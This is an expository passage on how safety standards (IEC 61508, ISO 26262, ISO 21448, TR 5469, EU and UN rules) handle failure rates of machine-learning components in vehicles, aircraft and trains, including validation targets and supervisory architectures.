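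The standards treat software failure rates differently. DO-178C, the software standard for civil aircraft, warns engineers not to infer a failure rate from a software level. IEC 61508 sets no numerical target for software failures, but its software part, IEC 61508-3, recommends probabilistic testing, in which engineers run the software on a statistical sample of inputs and estimate how likely it is to fail. It strongly recommends this testing for the final validation of SIL 4 software.

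### The AI entry in IEC 61508-3

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints, reviews the tables of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 row by row. It gives the full name of the AI entry, which is graded "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4, as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The entry is in the software architecture table, near other ways of handling faults at run time, such as error-detecting codes and retrying a failed operation.

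This supports Braband and Schäbe's narrow reading over Lundteigen's broader one. But dismissing the "not recommended" grade on the narrow reading does not bring the error rate into the failure budget. If the entry does not apply to such a network, the network is still software, and the rest of the tables apply to it. Its errors are then systematic failures, for which the standard prescribes methods but sets no rate.

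The entry may change, because TR 5469 lists it and the entry on dynamic reconfiguration as under review for future editions of IEC 61508-3. TR 5469 is informative, so nobody has to comply with it. The technical specification that follows it, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements.

### ISO 26262 and methods written for code

Prescribed methods can replace a numerical rate only if they work on a trained network. Salay and colleagues checked this for the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, whose software part lists 75 development techniques, 34 of which apply to single software units. They sorted those 34 by whether a developer could use them on an ML component unchanged, only after adapting them, or not at all.

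About 40% of the techniques did not apply to neural networks at all, such as the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose. A walk-through, in which reviewers step through the code together, would need adapting because they cannot read a network's weights that way. Fault injection works as it stands, since a tester can break connections in the network or change weights at random. Most of the "highly recommended" techniques that still applied were for the lower ASILs, so the list helps least at the higher ASILs, where the standard demands the most rigour.

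Salay and colleagues found a deeper problem with the specification. ISO 26262 assumes that developers specify a component fully and then check each step of the work against that specification, but an ML component has a training set instead. It may be impossible to write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian. Developers can still state partial requirements, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, and use them to filter out false detections.

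They recommended defining techniques by purpose. The rule about variable names, for example, exists to help people understand the code and find mistakes, so a standard could ask for any accepted technique that makes the implementation clearer. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) then adapted each requirement in the software part to supervised learning and added new ones to fill gaps. It described the understanding of how to use ML safely as "still in its infancy".

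Salay and colleagues largely agree that the failures are systematic. An ML component can have its own kinds of fault, such as a flaw in the training set or the learning algorithm, but such a fault can only raise the error rate, and the result is a wrong output for some input, as with most software failures. They conclude that the existing failure analysis applies. But they also write that designers must assume an ML component will fail periodically, and that at high ASILs better training data alone will probably not make the error rate acceptable. Those statements are hard to reconcile with counting the software's contribution as zero.

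ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, separates output insufficiencies from systematic errors and random hardware errors. If the flame detector were part of a vehicle, its failures to detect flames behind steam would most naturally count as output insufficiencies, because they are shortfalls in performance and not malfunctions. A coding mistake in the program that runs the network would be a systematic error, and a memory cell that fails with age would cause a random hardware error. Only random hardware errors belong in the hardware budget of ISO 26262, so this classification keeps ML misses out of that budget without treating them as ordinary software bugs.

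### The mixed position of TR 5469

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes, according to how far existing safety standards can cover it.

| Class | Can developers follow existing functional safety standards? | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | Apply the standards |
| II | In part | Find further requirements and methods for the rest |
| III | No | No known methods reduce the risk sufficiently |

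One product can contain elements of more than one class. The C++ libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic can be Class I, because developers can review them like any other code. The trained model that runs on them is more likely to be Class II or III.

TR 5469 mostly follows the systematic view. It presents its additional measures as an extension of the catalogue for dealing with systematic failures. On unpredictability, it says that AI models are often deterministic but that their output seems probabilistic when the environment is very complex. It proposes careful verification and validation as the remedy, and adds that solutions based on the development process are available more often than ones based on explaining the model.

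A later clause, on statistical evaluation, supports giving machine learning errors a rate. According to the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, engineers typically describe the performance of such systems statistically, even though many are deterministic once trained. They cannot obtain a hard upper limit on the error rate, but for a given distribution of inputs they can determine a confidence interval on the maximum error. The clause suggests treating the system as a normal mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour and cites Braband and Schäbe's 2020 paper as an example. Engineers may use such statistics when justifying a Class II or Class III technology. TR 5469 also regards probabilistic testing as applicable to AI and asks for a target probability and a test set to measure the actual one. It does not give the target or specify whether the result belongs with random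 hardware failures.

That clause of TR 5469 suggests that rare events with serious consequences should appear in the input data in proportion to their risk, and so more often than they really happen. If engineers build a test set that way, they see more of the dangerous errors, but the error rate on the set could mislead them because it is not the rate to expect in service. To estimate that rate, they have to weight the results back to the real frequencies. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes this correction.

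In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), safety consultant Peter Ladkin criticises TR 5469 on different grounds. He quotes a passage that divides an AI system into a model, which stores knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model to make a prediction, for example. According to the passage, existing software methods can often handle the algorithm. Ladkin accepts this division for some theorem provers but not for adaptive flight control. In one NASA experiment, the pilots of an MD-11 airliner gave their usual control inputs, and a network translated them into engine thrust commands and kept adapting during the flight. A network like that is part of the controller, and its output is a command that moves the aircraft, so Ladkin finds it implausible that existing software methods could cover it.

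The published text of TR 5469 differs from the one Ladkin quotes. It places the knowledge in the model's parameters and describes the model as computing an output from them. This description fits a neural controller better, which weakens part of Ladkin's objection. But the classification table supports Ladkin's conclusion that TR 5469 does not deal adequately with adaptive control. The table allows learning during operation only for AI that has no effect on a safety function, so it excludes a safety controller that learns in flight.

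Ladkin writes that statistical techniques could in theory be used to evaluate black-box software but remain controversial for safety. He does not object to failure rates here, but he says that an adaptive controller apparently has to be accurate on all inputs in its operational envelope, which, taken literally, allows no errors.

### The dispute in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a concept paper on ML applications that introduced the "ML constituent", an item of an aircraft system that contains one or more trained models. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, an August 2023 message to a mailing list of system safety specialists, Pai (2023) reported that EASA's paper accepted failure modes and failure rates as valid concepts for ML models. In Pai's view, this contradicted the agency's older position that software has neither.

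The same question had come up in the joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards. The committee was drafting ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe), guidance on developing aircraft products that use ML. The first issue covers supervised models trained offline, the frozen networks that the determinism argument is about. The drafters wanted regulators to accept the document as a way of complying with certification rules, and were partly aligning it with EASA's concept paper. Pai wrote that the topic was already controversial and that opinion divided as it had over conventional software.

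It is inconsistent to deny conventional software a failure rate because it is deterministic and then assign one to a frozen network, which is also deterministic. But DO-178C's objection is about the quality of the evidence. It gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". A regulator could consistently hold that nobody has a trustworthy figure for a conventional program, while an ML developer at least measures an error rate as part of the work. The regulator would still have to show that the measured rate deserves more confidence, which depends on the test data and operating conditions.

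EASA also trusts development methods less than the systematic view would suggest. Daniels and Tudor report that the agency does not accept these methods as the only protection against a shared error that could disable all of an aircraft's flight controls.

### The reply that chance lies in the demands

The standard reply comes from researchers in software reliability. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, accepts that a program which has failed on an input will fail on it again until someone removes the fault. Littlewood uses "systematic" to describe this mechanism, by which a fault produces a failure, rather than the failure process, which is the series of failures seen in use. Nobody knows when an input that triggers the fault will next arrive, so the time of the next failure is uncertain. Littlewood concludes that probability is as appropriate here as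 for hardware, although the details of the models differ.

The flame detector's network is deterministic, so if it is given a thousand copies of one image, it misses either none or all of them. It is equally deterministic when given a thousand different fires as they occur in the plant, but it misses about three of them if its true miss rate there is 0.003.

Engineers have set requirements on this basis. Littlewood mentions the software-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, which had to meet a probability of failure on demand of 0.001. The argument is also old. The mailing-list post *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* restates it in a passage its author first used thirty years earlier.

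Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, identify the mistake in the opposing argument as confusing "deterministic" with "predictable". Their clearest example is a pseudo-random number generator, a program designed to produce numbers that nobody can foresee. It always produces the same number from the same starting value, but in practice the only way to find out that number is to run the program. Statistics deals with uncertain outcomes, and an outcome can be uncertain even when a fixed rule produces it.

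Zhao, who also led the 2020 work that equated generalisation error with the PFD, expresses the reply with essentially the same sum over demands. Whether the program fails on a particular demand is fixed in advance, so all the randomness comes from the operational profile. The assessor is also uncertain about which demands cause a failure. Zhao notes that the sum illustrates operational testing and is not a calculation prescribed by IEC 61508.

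This simple version assumes that the program starts from the same state on each demand, an assumption that Daniels and Tudor attack with their counter. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) relaxes it by letting the output depend on the whole history of inputs, which are themselves random. Each fault then produces its own series of failures. If there are many such series, they are independent, and the failures in each are rare, then by a theorem of Grigelionis their sum behaves approximately like a Poisson process, in which the chance of a failure in the next hour does not depend on what has happened before. A rate per hour is then meaningful even for software with memory.

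A program whose only fault is a counter that overflows at a predictable time does not meet those conditions. Daniels and Tudor's examples are therefore still useful for checking whether the conditions hold, but they do not show that a deterministic program can never have a failure rate.

### Why methods alone do not give zero

The reply still has to explain why engineers should not treat a network like other software and leave its errors out of the sum. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer a way of thinking about what development methods achieve. DO-178C, for instance, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. Meeting them could give an assessor grounds for believing that the software has no faults at all. Let p₀ be the probability that it is fault-free, and q the chance that it fails on a demand if it is not. Then

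P(failure on a demand) = (1 − p₀) · q

P(no failure in n demands) = p₀ + (1 − p₀) · (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose that p₀, the probability that a program has no faults, is 0.9, and that q, its chance of failing on each demand if it does have a fault, is 0.01. Its chance of failure on a single demand is 0.001, and its chance of surviving 1,000 independent demands is about 90%. A program that is known to have a fault and fails on one demand in 1,000 has the same chance of failure on a single demand, but its chance of surviving 1,000 demands is only about 37%. The first program is more likely to survive because it may have no faults, in which case it never fails.

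A trained network rarely offers that possibility. Its developers have usually seen it make mistakes in testing, so p₀ is zero and the assessor must rely entirely on q. Better data and methods can make q smaller, but someone still has to estimate it. This is a stronger objection to the convention of counting software as zero than the argument about chance, because the convention depends on methods that keep the effect of faults negligible.

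*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences* takes a similar position, noting that systematic faults contribute to the failure rate a system actually achieves, even though the standards apply their targets only to random faults. It proposes forecasting how likely the remaining faults are to become active and comparing the forecast with a target derived from the fault tree. The paper considers this reasonable for data-driven components because faults are likely to remain in them and there are good techniques for estimating the effect of those faults. The target need not always be strict, because a warning that often fails to sound may still be better than no warning if the risk is very low.

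Developers can't estimate q by counting the defects they have removed. Littlewood and Zhao both cite Adams's 1984 study of large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once every 5,000 years. In Zhao's illustration, removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. Similarly, an ML team that corrects errors on a hundred unusual images could gain less than a team that fixes the detector's performance when steam obscures its view.

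### A probability of the program and its environment

The reply refutes the claim that deterministic errors cannot have a probability, but it does not change IEC 61508. Under that standard, the summed failure probability for a safety function still covers only random hardware failures, while prescribed methods address systematic ones. A network can have a meaningful failure probability, but the standard contains no instructions for adding it to the probability of a stuck valve.

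A failure rate also depends on both the software and its environment. Littlewood points out that people speak loosely of the reliability of software when they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. A supplier who sells the same flame detector to two plants therefore cannot honestly print one miss rate on the data sheet without stating the mix of fires it applies to.

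Daniels and Tudor use the Ariane 5 accident to make the same point against failure rates. Littlewood, who defends failure rates, wrote in 2000 that the reliability models could not predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

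## The case for setting the target on the whole driving function

If a failure rate depends on both the software and its environment, one option is to set the target for the two together. Automotive engineers do this under ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard. They reserve the hardware budget of ISO 26262 for faults and separately assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable when nothing in the car has broken. If a network misses a pedestrian in low sun, the miss counts towards a limit on how often the vehicle may cause harm.

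Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, considers setting the target on the whole driving function a good fit for trained models. Established methods for software faults are poor at finding errors caused by unsuitable training data or an unforeseen change in the environment.

### The steps of ISO 21448

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) go through the standard clause by clause in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, using automatic emergency braking as their example. Analysts start with hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as braking hard when there is nothing ahead. They drop a behaviour from the analysis if each hazard it could lead to is either harmless or generally controllable. Unintended braking stays in the analysis because it can cause a rear-end collision, which is neither harmless nor generally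 controllable.

The analysts then set an acceptance criterion, the highest rate of harm they will accept as residual risk. Next they search for weaknesses in the function and for the triggering conditions that expose them. For example, a network trained on too few images of steel bridges may report an obstacle when the vehicle drives towards such a bridge in low sun. If the function looks unlikely to meet the criterion, the engineers change the function, perhaps by adding a sensor or narrowing the ODD, and repeat the analysis.

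ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Engineers can test a known hazardous scenario by reproducing it, for example by recreating the bridge on a test track or in a simulation. They can't write a test for an unknown one, so the standard recommends exploring real roads and running long fleet trials. When a test driver finds the bridge problem, the scenario moves from unknown to known. The developers have to show that the risk from both kinds is acceptable, and after release the manufacturer has to check whether its risk estimate was right.

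A validation target turns an acceptance criterion into a pass mark for a particular test, such as a distance the car must drive without unintended braking. The criterion itself does not specify how to test whether the car meets it.

### Where the acceptance criterion comes from

The standard lists several rationales for accepting a risk. Each compares the new system with some benchmark.

| Rationale | The residual risk is acceptable if | Where the figure comes from |
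|---|---|---|
| Globally at least as good (GAME or GAMAB, from the French) | the system is no worse overall than what it replaces | accident statistics, or the criteria of established systems |
| Positive risk balance | the system prevents more harm than it causes | an analysis of the risk it removes |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | reducing it further would take unreasonable effort | an assessment of what further measures are feasible |
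| Minimum endogenous mortality | it adds very little to the natural death rate | mortality statistics |

The choice of criterion affects which accidents are acceptable, as well as how many. A positive risk balance permits a car to cause accidents that no human driver would have, provided that it prevents more, but ALARP could require the manufacturer to eliminate those accidents too if a cheap sensor would do it.

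### A target in kilometres

For emergency braking, the standard's example uses rear-end collisions caused by human drivers as the benchmark. The function exists to prevent such collisions, so it should not cause more of them than it could prevent. If the vehicles in a country drive M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

B = M/A

For illustration, if the distance driven, M, is 700 billion kilometres and the number of collisions, A, is 350,000, then the average distance per collision, B, is 2 million kilometres and the acceptance criterion is 5 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per kilometre. The standard suggests using the highest plausible M and the lowest plausible A, which makes the criterion stricter. Analysts can tighten it further with a safety factor, and they can correct for collisions that followed justified braking.

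To get from the criterion to a distance, the example treats every unintended braking as if it caused a collision. It also assumes that these events are independent and occur at a constant average rate. A car whose true rate is exactly at the limit a then has a probability of e^(−aτ) of driving τ kilometres without one. The analyst chooses the probability α that such a car passes by luck, and solves for the distance:

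τ = −ln(α)/a

The standard's example uses a confidence of 67%, so α is 0.33 and the distance is 1.109 ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁷), or about 2.2 million kilometres. Other choices give other distances:

| Confidence | Distance if no unintended braking is allowed | Distance if one is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 2.2 million km | 4.6 million km |
| 95% | 6.0 million km | 9.5 million km |
| 99% | 9.2 million km | 13.3 million km |

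ISO 21448 does not set a minimum confidence. At 67%, one car in three that is only just at the limit would pass. Raising the confidence to 99% multiplies the distance by about 4.2. (Betschinske and colleagues put the factor at 4.6, which is the value of −ln 0.01 itself.)

The team must also decide in advance how many events to allow. If it plans for none and one occurs after 2 million kilometres, it cannot extend the test to 4.6 million, because the extra distance gives a bad car a second chance to pass. It has to start a new test, and may first have to modify the car.

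The benchmark is too strict because it counts every unintended braking event as a collision, and most do not end in one. It is also too lenient, because emergency braking cannot prevent all rear-end collisions, so a function that caused as many as human drivers do would leave the roads less safe. If the benchmark is a much rarer event, such as a fatal accident, the same formula gives distances too long to drive before release.

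### Cheaper validation of residual risk

Betschinske and colleagues assess ten ways to shorten the drive without weakening the claim. The first divides the acceptance criterion into steps. For unintended braking to cause harm, another vehicle must be close behind, its driver must fail to avoid the collision, and the collision must be severe enough to count. The permitted rate of unintended braking is therefore

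permitted rate = a ÷ (P(exposed) × P(not controlled) × P(severe enough))

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose that a vehicle is close behind in 20% of cases, its driver fails to react in time in 25% of those, and every collision counts. The product is 0.05, so the car may brake unnecessarily once in 100,000 kilometres, and the distance to drive at 67% confidence falls from 2.2 million kilometres to about 110,000.

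That saving depends entirely on the three probabilities, and the usual calculation does not account for the uncertainty in them. It also assumes that only one kind of hazardous behaviour leads to the harm. A car that drives itself all the time helps to determine which situations it gets into, so a probability taken from human traffic may not apply to it.

A second approach divides the hazardous behaviour itself. Emergency braking acts wrongly only after it has falsely predicted a collision, and many false predictions pass before the brakes engage. So

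rate of unintended braking = rate of false predictions × share of them that lead to braking

False predictions are much more common than unintended braking, so engineers can measure their rate over a shorter distance. They must also estimate the share of false predictions that cause unintended braking. The chances of error in the two estimates add up, so two figures at 99% confidence support a claim at 98% or better. The share is difficult to estimate, and in earlier simulations by members of the same group, doing so from road data took additional driving. The team could instead use recordings from an older car model, but they would have to show that the old and new data produce the same pattern of false predictions, and nobody has yet worked out how to do this.

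Using a different statistical test reduces the required driving distance less than it seems to. A sequential test checks results as they come in, so a team can stop early or continue after an event. But with the chance of passing a bad car fixed at 1%, its shortest possible distance is shorter than the standard formula requires only if the team accepts a more than 92% chance of failing a good car.

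A Bayesian calculation with Jeffreys' prior, a common "non-informative" starting assumption, would cut the 2.2 million kilometres in the example to about 950,000. The reduction comes from the extra weight the prior gives to very low rates from the outset, not from new evidence. Betschinske and colleagues instead recommend a uniform prior, which gives the standard formula.

Near misses are another source of evidence. Daniel Åsljung and others fitted a statistical distribution to the closest encounters in ordinary driving and extrapolated from it to collisions. Their estimates agreed with traffic statistics and required much less driving than the standard test, but they varied with how the researchers measured closeness.

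Betschinske and colleagues give no overall figure for the effort these methods save. They find that every method has gaps or other substantial shortcomings and that none can fully replace road testing, though they describe their ratings as subjective. The largest reductions in the worked example came from probabilities that need separate estimates, so much of the work shifts from driving to justifying those estimates.

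### From the vehicle to the network

The developers of an ML component cannot work directly towards a number of collisions per kilometre. They need a requirement on the component's output, and Burton describes how to state one as a contract, in which the output must meet guarantees G whenever the input meets assumptions A about the road and the sensors. A guarantee for a pedestrian detector has to specify who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and how far hidden from view. It can also cap the number of consecutive misses.

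No one can prove such a contract for every input, so Burton treats the component as acceptably safe if

Σ P(i), over inputs that meet A and G ÷ Σ P(i), over inputs that meet A ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability of input i in the ODD, and AC is the lowest acceptable probability that the guarantees hold. This resembles Pai's sum for generalisation error, except that it leaves out inputs outside the assumptions and counts only deviations that break a safety guarantee. A box drawn a few pixels too wide around a pedestrian may be an error in the ML sense without breaking the contract.

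Burton's causal model links this figure to harm. A limitation in the training data or the model's architecture produces an insufficiency in the trained model. When a triggering condition exposes the insufficiency, the model gives a wrong output. Later processing may catch the error, for example by rejecting an implausible detection. The error can lead to an unsafe action only if that processing fails to compensate. Engineers can therefore reduce the risk at several points. The measured failure rate is one of Burton's four categories of evidence, and others cover the model's known weaknesses and how well the later processing works.

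Allocating the target takes a series of decisions. Hawkins (2025) works through an example for a camera system that recognises road signs in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide published by the British standards body BSI. The guide applies the 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles and assumes that engineers deal with hardware and conventional software faults elsewhere.

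| Level | Requirement in the example | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | No more than a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles | How many misses are acceptable |
| Single sign | A maximum probability of missing any one sign | How many signs the car will meet |
| Video frame | Correct detection in 95% of frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres | Speed, braking distance, frame rate, and how many detections the car needs before it acts |
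| Network | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 | How to weigh missed signs against false and misplaced ones |

Hawkins never states the permitted number of misses in the first row, so a reader cannot check whether the 95% follows from it. Suppose the car passes 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles and may miss one. The permitted miss probability is then 0.002 per sign, far stricter than a 5% miss rate per frame. The two can be compatible because the camera films each sign many times. But a detector could also reach 95% of frames by finding 19 of every 20 signs in all their frames and missing the other sign in all of its frames, in which case it would miss 25 of the 500 signs.

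The last step loses more information. Mean average precision is a score between 0 and 1 that combines how many real signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit. It stands in for three requirements: the 95% detection rate, a limit on false detections, and a rule that the system must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. A network that misses more signs could keep the same score by raising fewer false alarms. Hawkins says that the developer has to justify a score of 0.90 as sufficient for all three, and that the network must also maintain that score across specified levels of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.

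The false-detection requirement is also ambiguous. Under this requirement, the network must not detect a sign that is not there "with a probability > 99% per frame". A developer could read the 99% as the network's confidence in a detection or as a frequency over many frames, and the two readings would lead to different tests.

The allocation is not arbitrary, because braking distances and frame rates can be measured. But engineers have no rule for deriving a mean average precision of 0.90 from collisions per kilometre that is comparable to the rules for combining entries in a fault tree.

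### Hazards from components without an ASIL

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that the ASIL does not show which ML components need such a requirement. They write about components rated "QM" (quality management), to which ISO 26262 assigns no ASIL.

Under the ASIL scoring rules, a hazard with a severity of 1 and a controllability of 1 can't reach the total of 7 needed for ASIL A, because even the highest exposure score of 4 brings it only to 6. Under ISO 21448, the main questions are whether the hazard can cause harm and whether it is generally controllable, so any severity above 0 combined with any controllability above 0 calls for a closer look at the residual risk.

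Their example is a feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable motorways. The driver must still supervise the car. A perception network helps determine whether the road is suitable, for instance by checking the lane markings. If it wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the feature may switch on and prompt the driver to let go where the car still needs steering by hand.

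Abbaspour and colleagues rated this unintended activation QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible. Their SOTIF analysis of the same event gave a severity of 2 and a controllability of 2, meaning severe injuries are possible but drivers can normally avoid them. They identified a hidden flaw in what the network had learned as one possible cause, in which case no part would have broken. The ISO 26262 rating would have required no special safety work on the network.

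The example shows that a QM rating does not rule out a SOTIF hazard. It does not show that the hazard is too frequent, because Abbaspour and colleagues do not estimate the residual risk. They assume that it exceeds the acceptance criterion and therefore require the car to use diverse sensing methods to confirm that it is within its ODD.

### Counting harm instead of errors

A critic can object that ISO 21448 only moves the rate from the component to the whole driving function. Someone must still estimate how often the car will cause harm, and that estimate depends on the situations the car meets. Burton accepts that nobody can fully describe the distribution of those situations for automated driving, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in service. The distance test has the same weakness, so the standard requires the team to show that the test routes cover the relevant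 scenarios.

The argument for setting the target on the whole driving function is that harm can be counted more directly than network errors. Police and insurers record collisions whether a person or a computer was driving, so the system's collision rate can be compared with that of human drivers. No such statistic exists for how often human drivers misperceive a single moment of a scene. To count a network's errors, engineers need the correct label for every frame and a rule for how closely a bounding box must fit the object. A collision count also includes the effects of tracking, backup sensors and other drivers' reactions, so nobody has to calculate how many network errors those would have kept from causing a collision.

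This is a good argument for making the final judgement at vehicle level. It is weaker during development, when the team has few or no collisions to count. By the time enough have occurred, the manufacturer may have updated the software, and Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes can alter a system's behaviour considerably. The team also learns little from a collision total about which component to improve.

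Counting events that are more frequent than collisions gives quicker answers but takes more judgement, because someone has to decide whether the car braked without good reason or whether a predicted collision was false. Betschinske and colleagues still give priority to research on such precursors, partly because they show how the system goes wrong. A manufacturer that follows the vehicle-level approach will therefore still use component error rates as design requirements and early evidence, but the case for release will depend on whether the vehicle's overall risk is acceptable.

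### What approval rules require

European Union law makes the same distinction between faults and insufficiencies. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It uses "functional safety" for risks from malfunctions and "operational safety" for risks from other causes, including missed detections, fog and foreseeable misuse.

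The regulation defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria and derives the validation targets from them. It must take into account available accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art.

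The manufacturer also has to make the comparison both for the vehicle's overall risk and for each safety-relevant scenario. This is stricter than a simple positive risk balance, because a car that is worse than a human at noticing pedestrians at night cannot make up for it by being better on motorways. The approval authority checks samples of the manufacturer's reasoning and runs or orders its own tests. The JRC, the Commission's research service, devotes an appendix of its guidance to safety targets and acceptance criteria.

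Many of the regulation's binding figures limit how the vehicle moves. For example, if passengers may stand, its horizontal acceleration must normally stay within 2.4 metres per second squared. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left the rule on acceptance criteria unchanged but added requirements for cars that park themselves. These cars may drive at no more than 30 kilometres an hour and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in their path. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for a list of test scenarios, so a car shows that it complies with the collision ban by passing selected tests, without having to prove a collision rate of zero, which no amount of testing could do.

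The United Nations rules also rely on a comparison with human drivers. In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed it together. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must run audited safety management systems, show that their test environments are credible, monitor their vehicles on the road and demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

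The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft regulation is built around a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, and sets no single performance figure that every system must reach. The regulation takes effect only through each party's domestic rules. China, for example, was still preparing mandatory national standards in June.

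The UN benchmark is a "competent and careful" human driver. Draft guidance reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this as a general concept. It leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the concept and does not presume that any one approach is better. Two manufacturers could therefore justify different targets for similar cars, one starting from average accident rates and the other from a model of an attentive driver who never drinks or looks at a phone.

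A companion UN regulation would add common provisions for approving vehicles with automated driving systems. The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft on 30 July 2026 under the provisional number 185. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

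## The case for letting other channels carry most of the budget

A target for the whole vehicle doesn't specify how reliable each part must be. Many designers conclude that an ML component never needs to meet a strict failure rate alone, because other parts of the system can catch its errors. For example, designers can let a simple conventional system overrule the network, or add detectors so that the safety function fails only if all of them miss the same hazard.

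### A simple system that can block the network

Braband and Schäbe would count a network's errors against the random-failure budget, but they also describe a design that avoids this. A conventional electronic system with the required SIL uses a simpler algorithm to check every decision that could be dangerous, and blocks the unsafe ones. Safety then depends entirely on that system, so the network does not need an extensive safety assessment. The only other option they see is to use AI where its errors cannot hurt anyone.

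Suppose a network sets the burners of a furnace to save fuel, and a separate limiter reads a thermometer and shuts off the gas at 900 °C. The fault tree for overheating contains the thermometer, the limiter and the gas valve. The network's error rate is not added to their failure rates, but it determines how often the limiter has to act. If the network overheats the furnace every week, the limiter becomes a high-demand function, and the designer has to judge it by its PFH.

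The technical report TR 5469 describes a similar "supervision function". A conventional function calculates the acceptable range of outputs, and the system keeps the network's output within it. In a variant, a monitor watches the network and switches to a conventional controller or cuts the power when something looks wrong. The monitor has to act early enough for the machine to reach a safe state despite its inertia. If the limits are too tight, the system behaves like the conventional function and gains nothing from the network.

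Railways already divide control in this way. Automatic train operation drives the train, while automatic train protection stops it from going too fast or too far. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) cites an argument by Flammini and others that only the protection system needs SIL 4. The driving system could have a lower level, because the protection system keeps the train safe even if the driving system malfunctions.

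For cars, Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). One rule sets the minimum gap to the car in front:

gap = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the following car and w that of the car ahead. The following car may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b or harder, while the car ahead brakes at B at most. For example, if both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the minimum gap is about 40 metres. Engineers can use ordinary methods to verify a program that does this calculation, and the program can block a network's command to drive closer.

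But the rules require accurate positions and speeds for other cars, as Weast (2020) accepts in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*. If other road users behave as the rules assume and nothing else in the car fails, only a sensing failure can lead to an accident. The program can use the rules to check a network that plans the car's movements, but not to detect when the perception network has missed a car.

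### Why object recognition has no simple checker

The furnace limiter works because a thermometer measures the hazard directly. A supervisor checking a network's output that nobody is on the track would have to detect people itself. If a simple algorithm could do that reliably, the train would not need the network.

Simple checks on the output, such as Salay and colleagues' height limit for pedestrians, help with false alarms but not with missed pedestrians, because a miss produces no detection to reject.

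A monitor could instead look for images on which the network is likely to fail. TR 5469 warns that simple boundaries on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, particularly when each input consists of many numbers, as an image does. The network's own confidence is also an unreliable warning, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. A second network can act as the monitor, but the designer then has to show that it is sufficiently independent of the first.

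Designers therefore tend to check a detector with another detector. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a vehicle with a main perception path, in which a voter combines AI models, and a separate fallback path that uses no AI. However, *The Safety Shell* (2023) reviews designs of this type and finds that dissimilar perception systems often disagree about things that do not matter. In one design, these disagreements can trigger the fallback and stop the vehicle, so the vehicle is available less often.

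With a second detector in the design, the safety claim depends on how often both detectors miss the same object.

### Six channels on a freight train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculated how often a driverless freight train would miss an obstacle if it relied on several imperfect detectors. Their target was at most one dangerous miss in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour, corresponding to SIL 3). They considered this strict enough because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

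The design has three modules, each with two channels. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network, and each channel has its own camera, processor and power supply. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels detects one. The train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track, so the system misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

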